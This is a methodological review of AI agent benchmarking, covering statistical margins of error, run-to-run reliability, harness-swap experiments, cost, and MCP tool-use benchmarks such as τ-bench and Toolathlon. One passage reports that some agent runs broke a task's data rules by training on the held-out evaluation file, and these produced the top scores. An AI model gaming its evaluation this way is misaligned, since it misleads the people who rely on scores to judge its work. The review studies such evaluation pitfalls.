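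Extra memory has a smaller effect on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less of it. Anthropic ran 227 of these tasks ten times each, and five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. It also noticed that pass rates seemed to vary with the time of day, probably because its model's servers responded more slowly when they were busy, but it didn't measure this. It advises scepticism about leads below 3 points unless the setups are documented and matched.

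A Terminal-Bench reviewer reports that agents failed some tasks in version 3.0 because the budget was too small. For version 4.0, the maintainers used Anthropic's method, running the tasks with a large surplus of resources and then choosing limits that didn't affect the final scores. Every task now has a time limit of eight hours, which leading models rarely or never reach, according to Terminal-Bench. Claude Sonnet 5 still ran out of time occasionally. It used 21.6 billion tokens on the benchmark, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5.

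Anthropic had suggested a stricter limit on computing resources, just high enough to prevent needless crashes, so that agents would still have to manage their resource use. Version 4.0 removes nearly all of the pressure to do so. This makes its scores a better measure of what agents can do, but they are of little use to someone who wants to run an agent on a small machine.

### Margins of error

Even if every run repeated exactly, a score would depend on which tasks the benchmark happens to contain. Miller treats the tasks as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible tasks. For a score p on n pass-or-fail tasks, each attempted once, the standard error is

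SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

and the 95% confidence interval is p ± 1.96 × SE. A score of 80% on 500 tasks has a standard error of 1.8 points, so its margin is about ±3.5 points. A score of 60% on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 has a margin of about ±10.

These margins cover luck in the choice of tasks and luck in each attempt. Repeating every task K times reduces only the luck in the attempts:

SE² = (V_task + V_run/K) / n

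V_task is the variance that comes from some tasks being harder than others, and V_run is the average variance between attempts at the same task. In Bjarnason and colleagues' study, DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4% in its better harness, and the typical standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points. At those values, V_task and V_run each contribute about half of the variance of a single run's score. Ten runs would narrow the margin of error from ±4.2 points to ±3.1, and no number of runs could bring it below ±2.9. Repetition can help even less on other tests. Zhou and Wen's *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found that on 99 programming puzzles, it could narrow a model's confidence interval by at most 23%.

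*ExpertCrowd-SWE* reports two margins of error for each of seven current models, which were run five times each on 100 tasks. The margin from rerunning the agents was ±0.4 to ±1.9 points, and the margin that allows for the choice of tasks was ±3.3 to ±5.5 points.

Many leaderboards publish margins of error that cover only variation between runs. On Terminal-Bench 4.0 in October 2026, these margins were ±3.1 points for Claude Opus 5.5, which led with 64.8%, and ±2.9 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, which scored 61.8%. With 66 tasks and five attempts at each, also accounting for the choice of tasks would widen Opus 5.5's margin to about ±10. In later Terminal-Bench 4.0 results from Artificial Analysis, the top three models were within 3.1 points of one another, equivalent to two tasks.

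Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, criticises Terminal-Bench for reporting margins for reruns alone. Such margins are appropriate when people care about exactly those questions, as with a driving theory test whose questions are public. But hardly anybody needs an agent to do those 66 tasks. People want to know how it will do on similar tasks.

### Comparing two agents

Comparisons between agents are more precise than single scores if both agents attempt the same tasks. An unusually hard set of tasks lowers both scores, so much of the luck in the choice of tasks cancels out. Rankings can therefore still be useful when each score has a margin of ±10.

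Suppose that agent A solves 80% of 500 tasks and agent B solves 77%. If they had attempted different sets of tasks, the margin on the 3-point difference would be ±5.1. On the same set, only the tasks where they disagree matter. If A alone solves a tasks, B alone solves b, and the difference in scores is d, then

SE = √(((a + b)/n − d²) / n)

If A solves 48 tasks that B fails, and B solves 33 that A fails, the margin of error on A's lead is ±3.5 points, and the lead could still be luck. If those counts are 30 and 15, the lead is the same size but the margin is only ±2.6 points, so luck is a less likely explanation. Calculating the margin requires the results for each task, not just the two published percentages.

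Wang offers a rule of thumb for when those results aren't available, based on comparing many pairs of systems. The standard error of the difference between two systems' scores is usually about as large as the standard error of one system's score. At 80% on 500 tasks, a lead should exceed about 3.5 points to be taken seriously.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* shows the benefit of pairing results by task. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46.5% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 40.0%, and their separate confidence intervals overlap. With pairing, Fable 5.1's 6.5-point lead has an interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so Fable 5.1 is very probably better on tasks of this kind. Claude Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra by 3.6 points, but the interval runs from −1.4 to 9.7, so it is unclear which is better.

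Repeating runs also helps more when comparing two agents than when measuring one agent's score. Differences in task difficulty partly cancel out in a comparison, but the luck in each attempt doesn't, so luck makes up more of the remaining error. When Wang compared two versions of a model trained from the same starting point on SWE-bench Verified, the error from the choice of tasks was only about a sixth of the error from the attempts.

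The number of runs that each agent needs is roughly

runs = 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²

where σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the true difference. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold. With σ at 1.5 points, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that a 2-point difference takes 9 runs of each agent and a 1-point difference takes 36. Halving the difference quadruples the work. Even then, the result applies to those 500 tasks, and a different 500 could favour the other agent.

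A team that tests agents on a single task of its own can't average out run-to-run variation across tasks. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, asked agents to improve a program that predicts which American flights will leave late. They scored each resulting program on a million flights the agents never saw, using AUC, the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. They combined three agents with two open models and ran each pairing 52 times. The typical standard deviation within a pairing was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairings' averages. Comparisons based on three runs of each pairing put the weaker one ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

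These calculations leave out errors that affect every run in the same way. If a hidden test rejects good solutions, or a model remembers the fix, more runs only make the wrong estimate more precise. The formulas also assume that tasks are independent, but nearly half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from Django. An agent that is good with Django gains on all of those, so the benchmark's 500 tasks carry less information than 500 unrelated ones. Miller found that accounting for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension test. No benchmark is a random sample of software work either, since its builders chose tasks that a program could grade.

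### Succeeding every time

An agent's overall score can be stable between runs even when its results on individual tasks vary widely. Of the seven models in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Fable 5.1 had the overall score that changed least between runs, but its results on individual tasks varied the most. Good and bad luck cancel out over a hundred tasks, but not for someone who needs one particular task done.

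*τ-bench* (2024), a test in which agents deal with simulated customers, introduced pass^k to measure this. If c of n attempts at a task succeed, the estimated chance that k attempts would all succeed is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

The formula for pass^k uses the fraction from the pass@k formula, with successes in place of failures. With 8 successes in 10 attempts, there are 252 ways to choose five attempts, and 56 of them contain only successes, so pass^5 is 0.22. Only two attempts failed, so any five include at least one success, and pass@5, the chance of that happening, is 1.

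The average success rate can't distinguish an agent that always solves the same half of the tasks from one that has an even chance on every task. Both average 50%, but pass^5, the chance of solving a task in all five runs, is 50% for the first and about 3% for the second.

This difference affects the choice between the two leaders on *ExpertCrowd-SWE*. Opus 5.5 earned full marks in at least one of five attempts on 47 of the 100 tasks, and in all five on 9. GPT-6 Astra earned full marks at least once on 36 tasks, and all five times on 15. Opus 5.5 is therefore the better choice for someone who can make several attempts and recognise a good one, and Astra for someone who will use the first attempt.

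Picking the best of several attempts improves results, but picking by score alone can favour runs that broke the rules. In Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's experiment, keeping the best of three acceptable results typically raised the AUC by 0.0081, nearly as much as the difference between the best and worst pairings. But ten of the 312 runs broke the task's data rules, for example by training on the file reserved for evaluation, including the seven runs with the highest scores.

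### Whether reliability has kept up with average scores

In 2024, GPT-4o solved 61% of *τ-bench*'s retail tasks on one attempt but only 25% on all eight attempts, according to *Beyond pass@1* (2026). Newer models still show a gap. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking, and ran each task 20 times. Claude Opus 5 had an average success rate of 66.5% and succeeded all 20 times on 47.5% of the tasks. Kimi-K3 averaged 57.4% but succeeded all 20 times on only 17.6%. The averages alone don't show how much the two models differ in reliability.

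Opus 5's result over 20 attempts was 71% of its average, while GPT-4o's result over eight attempts was 41% of its average. The tests differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the best models' results have become more repeatable.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on GAIA, a set of research and file-handling tasks, and on 26 tasks from *τ-bench*. Accuracy rose considerably over that period, but overall reliability improved moderately on *τ-bench* and hardly at all on GAIA. Their reliability measure combines consistency between runs, resistance to rephrased instructions and tool faults, and how well a model's stated confidence matches its results.

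Part of this disagreement comes from the definition of reliability. Rabanser and colleagues wanted to separate reliability from ability, so they scored the consistency of outcomes on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always fails scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds. If a new model succeeds four times in five on a task that its predecessor never solved, consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0.36, although any user would prefer the new model. Consistency can therefore stay flat even as agents can be trusted with more tasks.

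The results on confidence are harder to explain away. Recent models' average confidence is closer to their success rate than earlier models' was, but on GAIA their confidence distinguishes failed attempts from successful ones no better than before. People who supervise agents need that distinction most, because it would let them know which work to check.

Neither study tested coding. In Bjarnason and colleagues' runs on SWE-bench Verified, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the tasks on average and 15.5% on all five attempts, while Devstral-2, in a different harness, solved 63.5% on average and 49.1% on all five. On *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Fable 5.1 earned full marks on 8.6% of its runs, and on all five attempts for one task. Opus 5.5 earned full marks on 26.6% of its runs, and on all five attempts for nine tasks. In coding, repeatable success does seem to rise with the average, though from a much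 lower level.

Near the top of the scale, it has to. If p is the average score, pass^k can't be lower than

1 − k(1 − p)

Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% on the repaired SWE-Bench Pro. If it averages 99.4% over five runs, it must solve at least 97% of the tasks in all five. An agent that averages 80% might not solve any task in all five runs, because it could fail each task once.

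## Experiments that change the harness and keep the model

To find out how much of a score depends on the harness, researchers keep the model and the tasks and swap the harness.

### What changes in a swap

Mini-swe-agent, a stripped-down relative of SWE-agent, is one of the simplest harnesses in wide use. It gives the model one tool, which runs shell commands, and about 800 tokens of instructions and tool definitions. It never shortens the conversation history, so an attempt ends when the history outgrows the model's context window. Claude Code starts with 16,600 tokens of these instructions and definitions, has separate tools for reading, searching and editing files, and condenses the conversation when it gets long. OpenCode, an open-source product, has similar features and starts with 7,000 tokens.

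Harnesses differ in many other ways. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) compared the source code of 13 open-source coding agents. The agents offered the model between 0 and 37 tools and, between them, used seven ways of shortening the history. Some followed a fixed sequence of steps, while others explored many possible patches in a branching search. Swapping one harness for another changes all of these at once, so the experiment measures their combined effect and can't show which of them caused it.

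### A swap compared with a rerun

Two runs of the same agent can differ by several points, so the effect of changing the harness is hard to judge without also rerunning the same agent unchanged. Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-swe-agent and OpenCode. They reran every model in at least one harness, and five of the seven in all three.

The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified. All seven models attempted the 45 tasks that reviewers had expected to take a developer more than an hour. A harness might matter most on these hard tasks. Four models also attempted 447 of the other tasks, enough to detect smaller differences. The table gives each model's average pass rate on the hard tasks (in per cent) and the largest difference between two runs in the same harness (in percentage points).

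| Model | Claude Code | mini-swe-agent | OpenCode | Largest difference on a rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 23.3 | 31.1 | 24.4 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 44.3 | 38.9 | 34.8 | 6.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 48.9 | 48.9 | 42.2 | 4.4 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 45.6 | 42.2 | 40.0 | 6.7 |
| HY4-Preview | 52.2 | 55.6 | 50.0 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 52.2 | 45.6 | 60.0 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.7 | 82.2 | 84.4 | 2.2 |

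Each harness had the highest pass rate with two of the models, and Claude Code and mini-swe-agent tied on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The harnesses' average pass rates over all seven models were within 1.5 points of each other.

Failing to find a difference doesn't prove there is none, so Liu and Han calculated how large a difference their results on the larger set could rule out. In eight of the twelve comparisons (three pairs of harnesses on each of four models), the whole 90% confidence interval lay within 5 points of zero. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-swe-agent differed by 0.2 points (interval −0.9 to 1.2), although Claude Code starts with about twenty times as much text.

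Using more than one run also prevented a false alarm. In the first run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, mini-swe-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant gap. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

Swapping the harness changed about as many individual results as rerunning the same agent did. On the hard tasks, two runs of the same agent typically had different results on 13% of tasks, and so did two runs of one model in different harnesses. Changing the model instead of the harness raised the figure to 26%. The agents also edited much the same files after a harness swap as after a rerun, even though their tools were different.

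The hard set is too small to show much about any one model. Two runs have different outcomes on about six of its 45 tasks. If the same harness solved all six, the probability of a split that lopsided by chance would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%, which is only just significant. The comparison would miss a real difference of 13 points about half the time. On the larger set, a single pair of runs can reliably detect a difference of about 5 points. The study is good evidence that none of these harnesses has a large advantage across models, but a given model could still gain a few points from one of them.

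### Exceptions for particular pairs

Some models did much better or worse in one harness than in the others. On the larger set, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two, probably because of a limit on the length of a single response. Claude Code prompted the model to continue when its limit cut off a response, which happened in 52 attempts. OpenCode didn't, and 33 of the 34 attempts that ended with a cut-off response failed. Liu and Han then raised OpenCode's limit on the affected tasks, and successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts. That fits the explanation, although the rise could be due to chance (p = 0.076).

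With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, however, OpenCode was 14 points ahead of mini-swe-agent. This lead appeared in both runs, but on the larger set the two harnesses were less than 2 points apart. A company that compared harnesses using only one model, or only one set of tasks, could easily choose the wrong harness for another model or set of tasks.

Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of the harness depends on the model. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports a more extreme case. It compared three harnesses with mini-swe-agent, using four models on 58 chains of coding tasks. None of the twelve swaps from mini-swe-agent to another harness improved a score. Seven made no clear difference, and the largest drop was 29.3 points, for GLM-5.3-Flash in OpenAI's Codex. This model broke existing tests much more often in all three alternatives than in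 mini-swe-agent. Liu and Han saw no comparable drop when they moved the same model to Claude Code and OpenCode, so the problem depends on the tasks or the harness as well as the model.

### Splitting the variation on SWE-Bench Pro V2

Dan and colleagues tested three open models, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Inkling, on all 642 tasks of the repaired SWE-Bench Pro. Each model made one counted attempt per task in each of mini-swe-agent, OpenCode and Pi, another open harness. GLM-5.3's scores varied by only 0.9 points across harnesses and Kimi K3's by 1.7, but Inkling scored 91.6% in OpenCode and 84.1% in Pi.

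Differences between tasks accounted for 32% of the variation in pass-or-fail results, differences between models for 2.7%, and differences between harnesses for 0.3%. Interaction between model and harness added 0.4%. The remaining 65% was variation between runs on the same task.

These percentages make the harness look less important than it was. Variance depends on squared differences, so a factor that moves scores a third as far has about a ninth of the variance. Average scores differed by 8.5 points between the best and worst models and by 3.0 points between the best and worst harnesses. Even the difference between models accounted for only a small share of the variance, because individual pass-or-fail results vary so much. A 3-point difference between harnesses can still change the order of a leaderboard.

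### Cost per solved task

Harnesses often differ more in cost than in score. If an attempt costs c on average and a share p of attempts succeed, the cost per solved task is

c / p

In Liu and Han's runs of GLM-5.3-Flash on the hard tasks, an attempt cost about 1.95 yuan in Claude Code and 0.54 in OpenCode. Claude Code passed 41 of 90 attempts and OpenCode passed 36, so each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 in OpenCode, including the money spent on failed attempts. The small difference in successes could be luck, but the difference in cost appeared in both runs. With Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive harness cost only 8% more per attempt than the cheapest.

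The cost depends on the model because every step sends the conversation so far back to it. Suppose that a harness starts with P tokens of instructions, that each step adds h tokens to the history, and that the agent takes n steps. If the harness never shortens the history, the model reads roughly

nP + hn(n − 1)/2

tokens in total. The second part grows with the square of the number of steps, so a harness with short instructions can still be expensive if the model takes more steps in it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 141 steps in mini-swe-agent and 104 in Claude Code. By this formula, the extra steps outweigh mini-swe-agent's shorter instructions once each step adds more than about 360 tokens. In practice, mini-swe-agent did use the most tokens with this model.

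Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, reported a far larger difference in token use. They ran two models once each on 50 terminal tasks in three harnesses. The pass rates for one model differed by at most 8 points between harnesses, but OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, another open-source agent. Part of this gap is probably due to how tokens were counted, which Vats and Golev list as a possible factor. For the model Qwen 3.6 Plus, Goose's figure works out at about 750 tokens per step, too few to include the instructions and a growing history. Dan and colleagues found smaller differences. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent, while GLM-5.3 used about the same number in every harness.

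### Studies that found large effects on scores

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested harnesses on GAIA's research and file-handling questions. The preregistered plan was to run five models in three harnesses, with three attempts at each of 139 questions. One harness was a plain loop of reasoning and acting, another had the model write a plan before acting, and the third gave the same model separate roles as planner, worker and reviewer.

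On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 points higher with its best harness than with its worst. For GPT-5.5, the gap on the same questions was only about 6 points. The 28-point gap excludes attempts affected by a software fault, which mostly hit the two more elaborate harnesses. If those attempts count as failures, the gap is 14 points. The 28-point figure may be too high if the fault was more likely to interrupt difficult questions, while the 14-point figure counts a fault in other software against the harness. The harnesses also had different tools, with a web browser in the plain loop and a search tool and text editor in the others. All the models ran with their reasoning mode off, so an explicit planning step may have helped more than it would in normal use.

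*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) reports 21,730 attempts by nine models on nine benchmarks, which included coding, scientific research, web browsing and customer service. On some benchmarks, it compared a harness designed for the task with a generalist one, in which the model acts by writing Python code. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, SWE-agent did better than the generalist harness in 11 of 12 comparisons. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) notes that, on the leaderboard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with SWE-agent and 34% with the generalist harness, while GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%.

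Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, in *Just a Wrapper?*, used the leaderboard's data to ask whether models or harnesses explain more of the variation. They began by predicting each agent's accuracy from its price and the benchmark:

ln(accuracy / (1 − accuracy)) = a + b × ln(price) + benchmark effect

The left side stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a point is harder to gain. The equation accounted for about 52% of the variation, after correcting for the number of terms. Gundlach and colleagues then added either a term for each model or a term for each harness, and the harness terms improved the prediction more. They call the analysis a first pass and note that most harnesses appear on only one benchmark, where the comparison is usually with the generalist.

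### Why the results disagree

The age of the models explains some of the disagreement. The Princeton leaderboard tested models from 2025 and earlier, and weaker models may need more help from their harness. But in Starace's experiment, Opus 4.7 gained more from the elaborate harnesses on the hard questions than the smaller Claude models did, contrary to the registered prediction that stronger models would be less sensitive. Large effects also occur with recent models. In *DeltaScience* (2026), which tests agents on scientific problems, moving the model HY4 from the CodeBuddy harness to DSH raised its score by 11 points (interval 6.7 to 15.4). Replacing HY4 with either of two other models in the same harness changed the score by only 5 or 6 points.

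When each score comes from a single run, chance could produce many of the gaps of a few points that companies advertise, but not a fall from 68% to 34%.

A harness may also score badly because of a poor adapter, the code that starts the harness on a task and collects its work. Liu and Han cite *Claw-SWE-bench*, in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one. That 54-point gain is larger than any difference between harnesses described above, so a large gap between harnesses should prompt a check of the adapters. Dan and colleagues had to repair some of the task environments before they could install Pi and OpenCode.

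Controlling for price probably explains much of Gundlach and colleagues' result. In the leaderboard's data, Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens and Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10, so price is a strong indicator of which model was running. If more expensive models tend to be stronger, the analysis attributes part of their advantage to price before it adds the model terms. It therefore compares models and harnesses at a given price, which is useful to a buyer but doesn't show that harnesses affect raw scores more than models do.

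The type of task seems to matter less than one might expect. Liu and Han also ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 400 spreadsheet tasks and 150 data-analysis tasks. On the spreadsheet tasks, they ruled out a difference of more than 2 points between any two harnesses. On data analysis, Claude Code had the highest score in the first run and the lowest in the second. Web research may be different, because the harness determines how the model reaches the web. But the 34-point gaps on the Princeton leaderboard were in coding, so the type of task can't be the main reason that harnesses matter more in some experiments than in others.

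A more convincing explanation is that the Princeton team's harnesses differed more from each other than Liu and Han's did. Liu and Han compared three well-developed coding harnesses that all let the model use a shell freely, while the Princeton team compared a specialised harness with a generalist one that required every action to be written in Python.

How much the harness matters relative to the model also depends on which models are compared. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) ran 18 models in the same five harnesses on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records. The typical gap between the best and worst model in one harness was 47.9 points, and the typical gap between one model's best and worst harness was 8.3. Among the five highest-scoring models, the gap between models shrank to 7.9 points, while the gap between harnesses grew only slightly,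 to 9.6. Each score came from 900 attempts, so chance variation between runs would typically produce a gap of less than 4 points between the best and worst of five equally good harnesses.

The same applies to studies that divide up the variation on public leaderboards. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, estimated the contributions of model, harness and pairing from 166 runs on SWE-bench Verified:

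ln(P / (1 − P)) = model + harness + pairing − task difficulty

The model accounted for 53% of the variation in ability and the harness for 38%. But 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one harness, so the two effects are nearly impossible to separate. In a group of 35 runs where models and harnesses overlapped, the model accounted for 81% and the harness for 14%, though with wide margins of error. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has much more overlap, the shares were 88% for the model and 8% for the harness.

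Even 8% isn't negligible, because the models on that leaderboard range from very weak to very strong. By Bulut's estimates, moving from an average harness to one a standard deviation better would raise an agent's chance of solving a task from 50% to about 61%. The gain would be smaller on tasks that the agent nearly always solves or nearly always fails. These data come from teams that chose their own models and harnesses, so they don't prove that the harness caused the difference.

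Together, the experiments suggest that swapping one mature, properly connected coding harness for another usually changes a score by a few points. Gaps of 10 points or more occur mostly when a harness restricts the model in an unusual way or works poorly with a particular model.

### Models tuned to one harness

A developer can train a model inside the harness it sells. Gundlach and colleagues speculate that Anthropic may benefit from improving Claude and Claude Code together, since Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code on one of the leaderboard's benchmarks. Training can make a model dependent on a particular harness. Liu and Han cite an experiment by Thangarajah and colleagues in which models trained on records from one harness lost as much as 29 points when moved to another, while the same models' scores varied far less before that training.

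There is less evidence that this gives the leading products a large advantage. In Liu and Han's runs, Claude Opus 5.5 scored no higher in Claude Code on the hard tasks. On the larger set, it scored about 2 points higher in Claude Code, which could be chance. Koc and colleagues' results are also mixed. These are some of their pass rates, in per cent.

| Model | Pi | Hermes | OpenClaw | Claude Code | Codex |
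|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.3 | 64.7 | 62.4 | 55.4 | 64.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.0 | 65.3 | 60.0 | 63.0 | 60.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62.6 | 64.7 | 63.0 | 53.2 | 63.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 35.9 | 36.9 | 37.4 | 41.9 | 37.4 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 34.1 | 27.3 | 33.3 | 35.4 | 19.6 |

Of the three Claude models tested, only Sonnet 5.5 did best in Claude Code, and only one of OpenAI's five did best in Codex. But all five OpenAI models scored lowest in Claude Code, so a mismatch with a competitor's harness may hurt a model more than its own developer's harness helps it. Five Chinese models, including MiMo-V2.6-Pro, did better in Claude Code than in any other harness they ran in, so the OpenAI models' low scores there aren't due to a general fault in Claude Code.

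The best pairing may also depend on the task. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that models and harnesses differed more in which tasks suited them than in overall strength. Liu and Han looked for tasks on which one harness reliably did better and found none, but they had only twelve cases. Choosing a harness for each kind of task would require repeated runs to tell a real strength from a lucky result.

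### One common harness or each model's best

A leaderboard can run every model in the same harness or run each one in the harness that suits it best. Zhu, Sun and colleagues argue in *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* (2026) for a common harness when the aim is to compare models. They compare this to a wind tunnel, where engineers hold air speed and temperature constant to compare two wing shapes. They accept that products should keep competing through their harnesses, and that comparing products answers a different question.

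But a common harness can favour one model. In Koc and colleagues' results, Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6 Astra by 7.6 points when both run in Claude Code and loses by 4.3 when both run in Pi. A neutral harness such as Pi avoids an obvious conflict of interest, but it may still happen to suit one model better. A common harness is more reliable for separating strong models from weak ones than for ranking the leaders. Bulut estimated the strength of 25 models from their Terminal-Bench runs in other harnesses, and the estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the models' results in Terminus 2, the benchmark's own harness.

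Gundlach and colleagues recommend using the harness people will work with to predict everyday performance, and taking the best result from several harnesses to find the most a model can do. The second approach suits safety evaluators, but the highest score partly reflects luck. If five harnesses are equally good and a score's standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points, the best of the five scores will on average be about 1.7 points too high. Rerunning the winner and reporting only the new score removes this bias. A developer with more time to tune a harness still has an advantage, which is reasonable when comparing products but misleading when comparing models.

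Testing every model in every harness would give the most information, but it is expensive. Bulut suggests running each new model in one reference harness and a few strong models in each new harness. With 20 models and 10 harnesses, a full grid takes 200 runs, while Bulut's design takes 47 if three models are run in every harness. The results could be used to predict scores for the untested pairs, but Bulut's predictions were off by 4 to 7 points on average, too much to rank models with close scores.

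## Benchmarks that require outside services

In most of the harness experiments, the model worked on a folder of files through a command line. People also connect agents to email, calendars, databases and online shops, usually through MCP, a standard for making outside services available to a model as named tools. Other benchmarks test whether agents can complete tasks that require these services.

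### From single calls to conversations

The simplest of these tests ask for one tool call. The model gets a request and a list of functions, and the grader checks whether it chose the right function and filled in the right values. For example, a model with access to a weather service should answer a question about rain in Oslo by calling the service with Oslo's latitude and longitude. The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) began with tests of this kind, and its third version added 800 tasks that take several turns. These tasks are still short. *The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao et al., 2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 needed an average of 3.8 turns of tool calls per task, and that the functions act on artificial data rather than working software.

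*τ-bench* put the calls inside a conversation. A language model plays the customer of a shop or an airline. The agent has to find out what the customer wants, look up and change records in a database, and follow a written policy. The grader then compares the final database with the correct one. If the customer insists on a refund that the policy forbids, the correct database contains no refund, and an agent that grants one fails the task however well it handled the conversation. *τ-bench* has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, according to *MUA-RL* (2025), a paper on training agents to deal with users. GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, solved fewer than half.

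Sierra, the customer-service company behind the test, has released two successors. τ²-bench (June 2025) added 114 telecom tasks in which the customer can also take actions. For example, an agent helping someone with a faulty phone may have to talk the customer through changing settings and rely on what they report back. τ³-bench (March 2026) added spoken conversations and tasks that depend on a large collection of internal company documents. It also corrected some of the older tasks, so scores from before and after the corrections aren't strictly comparable.

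The best models score about 85% on the older tasks in text, according to Sierra, and the best voice model scored 67% in April 2026, up from 30% eight months earlier. The banking tasks, which test searching company documents, are harder. Sierra reported a best score of about 37% on them earlier in 2026. In the latest results from Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, Qwen3.8 Max leads with 51.3%, less than a point ahead of the next two models.

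### Many services at once

MCP gave benchmark builders a common way to connect one agent to many applications. *MCP-Universe* (Luo, Shen and colleagues) tests agents on work ranging from financial analysis to 3D design. *MCPMark* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses five services: GitHub, the note-taking application Notion, a database, a web browser and a file system. Toolathlon (Li and colleagues) covers both everyday and professional applications. *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) has the most tasks of the four.

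| Test | Services | Tools | Tasks | Grading | Early top score (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Universe | 11 | 133 | 231 | Programs, some of which look up live answers | GPT-5, 44.2% |
| MCPMark | 5 | about 50 | 127 | A script for each task checks the final state | GPT-5, 52.6% |
| Toolathlon | 32 | 604 | 108 | A script for each task checks the final state | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 38.6% |
| MCP-Atlas | 36 | 220 | 1,000 | A language model checks facts in the answer | Claude Opus 4.5, 62.3% |

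A benchmark can include many services but rarely require an agent to carry information from one to another. Each MCPMark task stays within a single service, as do about 90% of the tasks in MCP-Universe. In MCP-Atlas, 98.6% of tasks require at least two services. MCPMark is demanding in a different way, because its tasks involve creating, changing and deleting things, and models took an average of 16 turns per task.

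The instructions in MCPMark average 289 words. Li and colleagues object that such detail does part of the planning for the agent, and the instructions in their benchmark, Toolathlon, are shorter and vaguer. In one task, the agent has to update a researcher's home page after papers are accepted and work out for itself which files to edit.

The clearest rise in scores has been on MCP-Atlas. By October 2026, according to Scale AI, Muse Spark 1.1 had reached 88.1% and Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 87.2%, each with a margin of error of about two points. Part of the rise came from changes Scale AI made in April, when it upgraded the grading model, added retries after temporary tool errors, and replaced a limit of 20 turns with a limit of 100 tool calls. Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 62.3% in Scale AI's *MCP Atlas* ranking of December 2025 to 69.8% after the changes. Gemini 3 Pro rose from 54.1% to 70.3%,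 going from eight points behind Claude Opus 4.5 to a tie, while o3 Pro gained less than a point. Because Scale AI made the changes together, and the models' reasoning settings may have changed too, nobody can tell from the scores which change mattered most.

Few later scores are available for the other tests. Gemini 3 Pro scored 50.6% on MCPMark in December 2025, slightly below GPT-5's original result. In June 2026, LLM Stats' page of published *MCP-Universe* scores listed only DeepSeek-V3.2, at 45.9% as reported by its developer. A single open model's score is a poor guide to what the best systems of 2026 could do on that test.

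### A personnel task from request to final state

In one Toolathlon task, the agent has to copy job applicants' details from a folder of CVs into a Notion page called HR Record, without changing any wording, and delete the sample entries already there. It must also send a rejection email with a set text to everyone who applied for a job that isn't open, and to nobody else. The agent has to find out which jobs are open without being told where to look.

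The agent was Claude Sonnet 4 in a simple harness, with tools for files, PDFs, Notion and email. It completed the task in 45 tool calls.

1. It listed the folder and found ten CVs.
2. It searched Notion for the HR Record page and found three databases there. One gave the number of openings for each job, and another held the sample candidates.
3. It read the CVs with the PDF tool.
4. It tried to delete a sample entry with a tool for editing blocks of text, and Notion returned an error. It switched to the tool for editing pages, which worked, and deleted the rest.
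5. It tried to add the first candidate and got another error. It corrected the format, entered the candidate's name, email address, job, school and degree, and then added the other nine.
6. It emailed the four candidates whose jobs had no openings, three of whom had applied to be securities traders.
7. It called a tool that declares the task finished.

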